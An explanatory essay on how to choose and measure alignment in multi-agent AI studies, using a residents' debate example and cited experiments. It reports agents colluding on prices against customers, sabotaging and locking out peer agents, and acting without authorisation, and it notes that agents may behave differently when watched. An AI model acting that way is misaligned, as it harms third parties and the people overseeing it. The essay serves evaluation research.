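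| Informed preferences | Support the park if she would do so on learning that it includes a new step-free path | A fully informed person can still want to harm herself or others |
| Interests | Secure her mobility, whatever she asks for | An act can be in someone's interest and still be wrong, such as theft |
| Values | Look for a plan that is fair to all four residents | People disagree about values and about who may choose them |

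The objection to revealed preferences is especially clear in Dina's case. She stays at home because of the road, but an agent that learned only from her behaviour would treat her staying at home as a reason not to repair the road.

Informed preferences also affect how we interpret the change in Carl's agent. If the agent learned during the debate that the council would resurface the road next year anyway, Carl might have changed his mind too. D and S would be the same, but the agent would have served him well.

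Gabriel favours alignment with values, because principles can leave people free to direct their agents and still set limits, for example on harming others. Since people reasonably disagree about morality, Gabriel looks for principles they could accept as fair rather than for the true moral theory. One method is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. Four residents who didn't know which of them used a wheelchair would probably want the street to be passable before anyone got a park. That choice would justify the access norm regardless of who won the debate. However, the choice is hypothetical, so an experimenter who relies on it should publish the reasoning and let others dispute it.

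### Preferences or the norms of a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. People form preferences from their values and reasons, and those preferences change with experience and circumstances. Preferences can also be incomplete, because some options are too different for a person to rank. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adds that a preference ordering doesn't record why someone holds it. Carl and Dina both prefer the road over the park and get the same payoffs, and only their reasons show that Dina's claim is more urgent.

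Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow norms that suit their social roles, and they want the people affected to negotiate and agree on those norms. They suggest that a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, leaves hard choices to that person, understands the values behind a request, and respects other people. They think developers already train models this way but don't describe it in these terms. For example, annotators who rate a model's replies for harmlessness are applying a standard rather than reporting their own preferences.

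Different roles call for different norms. A representative should be loyal to one side, but *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) uses a model as a neutral intermediary between two negotiators, and it should not be loyal to either. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) lists four requirements for personal delegates: maintaining the user's preferences, negotiating under uncertainty, honouring commitments, and updating shared plans while keeping the user in mind. An experimenter could check most of these in a transcript. Dina's agent would fail the first requirement unless it had learned something that would have changed her mind.

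The main advantage of preferences is that an experimenter can collect them from a client before the simulation starts, whereas someone has to write the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't offer a definitive set of norms for assistants, and they accept that many existing social norms are oppressive. *Full-Stack Alignment* also calls for richer models of value but describes them as still mostly theoretical.

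Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept preference matching for narrow tasks where people readily trade one thing off against another, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. Preferences are therefore probably enough to judge an assistant that schedules a meeting. They are less adequate when the user hasn't decided what they want. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that current frontier models systematically fail to distinguish cases in which a user's stated preferences determine an action from cases in which they don't. An agent built on such a model may do something the user never authorised and present it as the user's wish. A preference-matching score has no correct answer for these cases, but under a role norm the agent should ask the user.

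The two views can be combined, with preferences as evidence about what the client wants and the norms of the role determining what the agent may do with that evidence.

An experimenter who uses preferences must also decide how to combine them when there are several clients. A plain average favours the park if Ana and Ben want it strongly enough. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss alternatives that give priority to the people most affected, or put all the weight on whoever objects most strongly. A rule that ranks plans by their lowest payoff would always choose the compromise, whose lowest payoff is 6, over the park, whose lowest is 0.

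### One combined standard or several scores

Carichon and colleagues want researchers to consider three standards at once, a combination they call holistic alignment. Objective alignment means the agents' objectives fit together well enough to complete the task. Human value alignment means the agents respect fundamental human values. Preferential alignment means each agent follows its own user's preferences.

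In their example, four agents have to arrange the delivery of medical aid after an earthquake. The agents represent a humanitarian organisation, two national governments and a logistics company. All four want the aid to arrive, but the humanitarian organisation wants to distribute it by need, each government wants its own citizens to come first, and the company wants to keep costs down. Human values require the agents to protect life, respect international law and avoid bias in the distribution.

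The best argument for the combined standard is that success on one kind of alignment can cause failure on another. The agents might agree on routes quickly because they all adopt the priorities of the government that controls the airspace. Someone who measured only delivery speed would count this as a success. *ValueFlow* (2026) notes that evaluations of multi-agent systems typically use measures such as accuracy and efficiency, leaving changes in values largely unexplored.

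However, Carichon and colleagues call for ways to measure holistic alignment and don't provide any. They also acknowledge that no plan may be best in every respect. In that case they recommend considering Pareto-optimal plans, meaning plans that nobody can improve in one respect without making them worse in another. This may not narrow the choice much, as three invented plans show:

| Plan | Aid delivered in time | Distribution by need | Parties' preferences met | Average |
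|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest routes, mostly within one country | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Strictly by need | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Equal shares for both countries | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

None of these three plans is better than another in every respect, so all are Pareto-optimal within this set. They also have the same average, although the first would leave many of the worst-hit people without help.

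Some of the conflict comes from the standard itself, because an agent that faithfully puts its own country's citizens first can't also distribute aid without bias. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Henselmans, Libert et al., 2026) goes further and argues that it is impossible to align a single system fairly with several parties at once. That argument concerns one system, not four agents with one client each, but anyone who calculates a single score for the group also has to weigh the parties against one another.

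Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, combined agreement and the quality of the final answer in one score. They trained a model on 1,100 dilemmas. Two copies of the model discussed each dilemma from opposing positions, such as cutting costs and maximising quality. A judge model then rated their final answer from 0 to 5 for "collective agency", a standard made up of knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. If the copies didn't agree within seven turns, the score was 0.

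A score of 0 can therefore mean that the agents reached a worthless agreement or none at all. The rule also penalises an agent for walking away from a bad deal, which a faithful representative sometimes has to do. For evaluation, the researchers measured collective agency and conflict resolution separately. Training a single agent only for collective agency could make it worse at resolving conflicts, because its answers were consistent with the value but too abstract to settle the disagreement. Training on negotiations produced similar collective agency and much better conflict resolution. A combined score would have obscured what each kind of training had changed.

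Carichon and colleagues are right that researchers should measure the three kinds of alignment in the same runs, because otherwise they can't see when one undermines another. But they should keep the scores separate. If they need a single yes or no, setting a minimum for each score is safer than averaging them. With a minimum of 0.5, only the plan with equal shares would pass. A different minimum could rule out all three plans, so researchers should justify the number they choose.

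### A procedure for choosing

The residents' debate shows what can go wrong when researchers choose a notion carelessly, and each of these steps guards against one such mistake.

1. **State the decision that the study should inform.** A council that wants to let agents negotiate for residents needs to know how well they represent people. A company that wants its agents to stop arguing and pick a supplier may only need agreement. The same transcript could be good news for the company and bad news for the council.

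2. **Name whose interests count, including people who have no agent.** In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), between three and eight agents sold goods in a simulated market. When they had a private channel, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Their goals had become compatible and they were serving their own profits, but a study that included only the sellers would miss the harm to customers.

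3. **Pick one primary notion.** With five verdicts on one debate, a researcher who chooses afterwards can report almost any conclusion.

4. **Add a second notion that could contradict the first.** Agreement and goal conflict would be a poor pair for the residents' debate, because both come from the same four stances and improve together. The residents' payoffs are separate information and could show that an apparent success was a failure.

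5. **Fix the measure and the threshold beforehand.** This includes the model, the prompts, the group size and the number of runs, all of which have changed results in earlier experiments.

6. **Say what result would count against the hypothesis.** It also helps to specify which results would leave the question open, so that a weak result doesn't become a success by default.

### Do agents represent their clients faithfully?

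Clients' satisfaction can be a poor guide to how well their agents served them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded the belongings of 69 employees in four parallel markets. In two of them, each person had an equal chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus users completed about two more deals. The median price was $12, and for the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less.

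The clients didn't seem to notice a difference. They rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

Price isn't a perfect standard either, since a client may care more about getting the right item than about saving two dollars. One agent bought an employee the exact snowboard he already owned. It had judged his taste accurately, but he probably wouldn't have wanted a second one, so the purchase served his revealed preferences better than his informed ones.

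Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) used a better standard, comparing each employee's ranking of ten books with the ranking their agent produced after a five-minute chat. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their clients. A study should therefore score an agent's knowledge of its client separately from its bargaining, because better bargaining won't help an agent that is pursuing the wrong book.

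Clients may also want something other than the best outcome. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* cites a study by Zhu and colleagues in which more than 200 people preferred an adviser that kept them in control, although they got better outcomes when an agent negotiated for them. Which of the two served them better depends on how much their control should count, and the experimenter has to decide that before comparing them.

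Suppose an organisation is deciding whether to let agents settle small disputes without the client's approval. The client's interests come first, but the other side is entitled to honest treatment. The primary notion of alignment is therefore fit with the client's informed preferences. Before the negotiation, the client reads the relevant facts and scores the possible outcomes. The measure is the client's payoff as a share of the highest payoff the client could have received from a deal the other side would have accepted, and the organisation might require an average of 80%.

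The second notion is conduct in the role, which means the agent stays within its authority, keeps confidences and doesn't deceive anyone. An agent could get an excellent deal by lying, so the two notions can conflict.

An average below 80% would count against the hypothesis. So would a result that hardly changed when the experimenter gave the agent another client's preferences, because the agent would then be making the same sort of deal for everyone. This check seems worthwhile because telling agents in *Project Deal* to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on their sales or, after allowing for higher asking prices, on their earnings.

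The experimenter should also run the negotiation with and without the client present. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) introduces PRESENT, a framework that keeps the negotiation game the same and varies the client's involvement. If agents behave differently when the client is involved, tests with an attentive client may not predict how they act unattended.

### Does a group stay safe under pressure?

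A peaceful ending doesn't prove that a group behaved well. In another experiment from *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, three copies of a model, initially unaware of one another, each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. Each quickly assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work and locked one another out of the system.

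Anthropic classified 120 episodes per model by how the conflict ended: by force, by passivity (all but one agent gave up), by truce, or not at all. In most episodes with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or not at all, while 98% of episodes with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce. But in some of the Mythos episodes, one agent first won by force and later reversed what it had done. Researchers would count these episodes as safe if they scored the ending, but not if they scored the agents' conduct.

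When a company is deciding whether to give a group of agents access to shared systems, the people whose interests matter include anyone who depends on those systems. The primary notion of alignment is acting on human values, which here means following a rule against interfering with others' work without permission. The measure is the share of runs in which any agent breaks this rule, even if it apologises afterwards.

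A group that did nothing would pass this test, so the second notion is usefulness, meaning whether the agents complete the work or, if their instructions conflict, ask a person to decide. Agreement would be a worse choice because a group can agree on the wrong answer. When Anthropic distributed facts among four agents so that the shared facts favoured the wrong option, groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on the other models did so 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

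The threshold determines how many runs the company needs. Suppose it will accept violations in at most 1% of runs. If the true rate were 1%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no violations in 300 runs, so 300 runs without a violation are just enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. With 120 such runs, the company could only conclude that the rate is below about 2.5%. In a study of 300 runs, it could decide in advance that no violations would support the hypothesis, one to six would be inconclusive, and seven or more would count against it, since a rate of 1% would produce seven or more only about 3% of the time.

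These figures apply only to the kinds of pressure tested. To learn whether the group itself causes the problem, the company would also have to test single agents under the same pressure.

### Does a simulation reproduce human opinion?

For this question, the standard is what people think, including their mistakes and prejudices. An agent that becomes better informed or kinder than the person it represents makes the simulation less accurate.

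Suppose the council wants to use the agents' debate to predict how residents would respond to a public meeting. The residents' interests count, particularly those of minorities whose views a simulation might lose. The primary notion is a match between each agent's change of opinion and that of its human counterpart, measured by the update error. To test this, the council has to hold some real meetings. Suppose the four residents meet and end at +0.8, +0.5, −0.3 and −0.6:

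| Resident | Person's change | Agent's change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ben | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0.2 |
| Carl | +0.3 | +1.1 | 0.8 |
| Dina | +0.2 | +1.3 | 1.1 |

The update error is the average of the differences, 0.55. To interpret it, the council can compare it with the error from assuming that nobody would change their mind, which is only 0.15. A reasonable threshold is that the simulation must beat this no-change forecast by a margin set in advance, over many meetings that the model can't have read about in training. If it doesn't, the council would do better to survey the residents once and skip the simulated debate.

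The second notion is the spread of opinion in the group. The residents' standard deviation fell from 0.71 to 0.57 in the real meeting, while their agents' fell to 0.10, so the agents nearly reached a consensus where the residents still disagreed. The spread can also match when the individual agents are wrong. If Ana's and Ben's agents had ended at −0.3 and −0.6, and Carl's and Dina's at +0.8 and +0.5, the standard deviation would also have been 0.57, but each agent would have been on the opposite side from its resident.

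Agents should also be able to answer that they are undecided. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* warns that a model that confidently combines incomplete preferences can create a consensus that doesn't exist in the data.

Even an accurate simulation only predicts what residents would think. Gabriel stresses that people's existing beliefs and choices can't settle what ought to happen, because people can be mistaken. If the council also wanted to use the simulation to choose between the park and the road, it would need to repeat the procedure from the first step, because that is a different decision.
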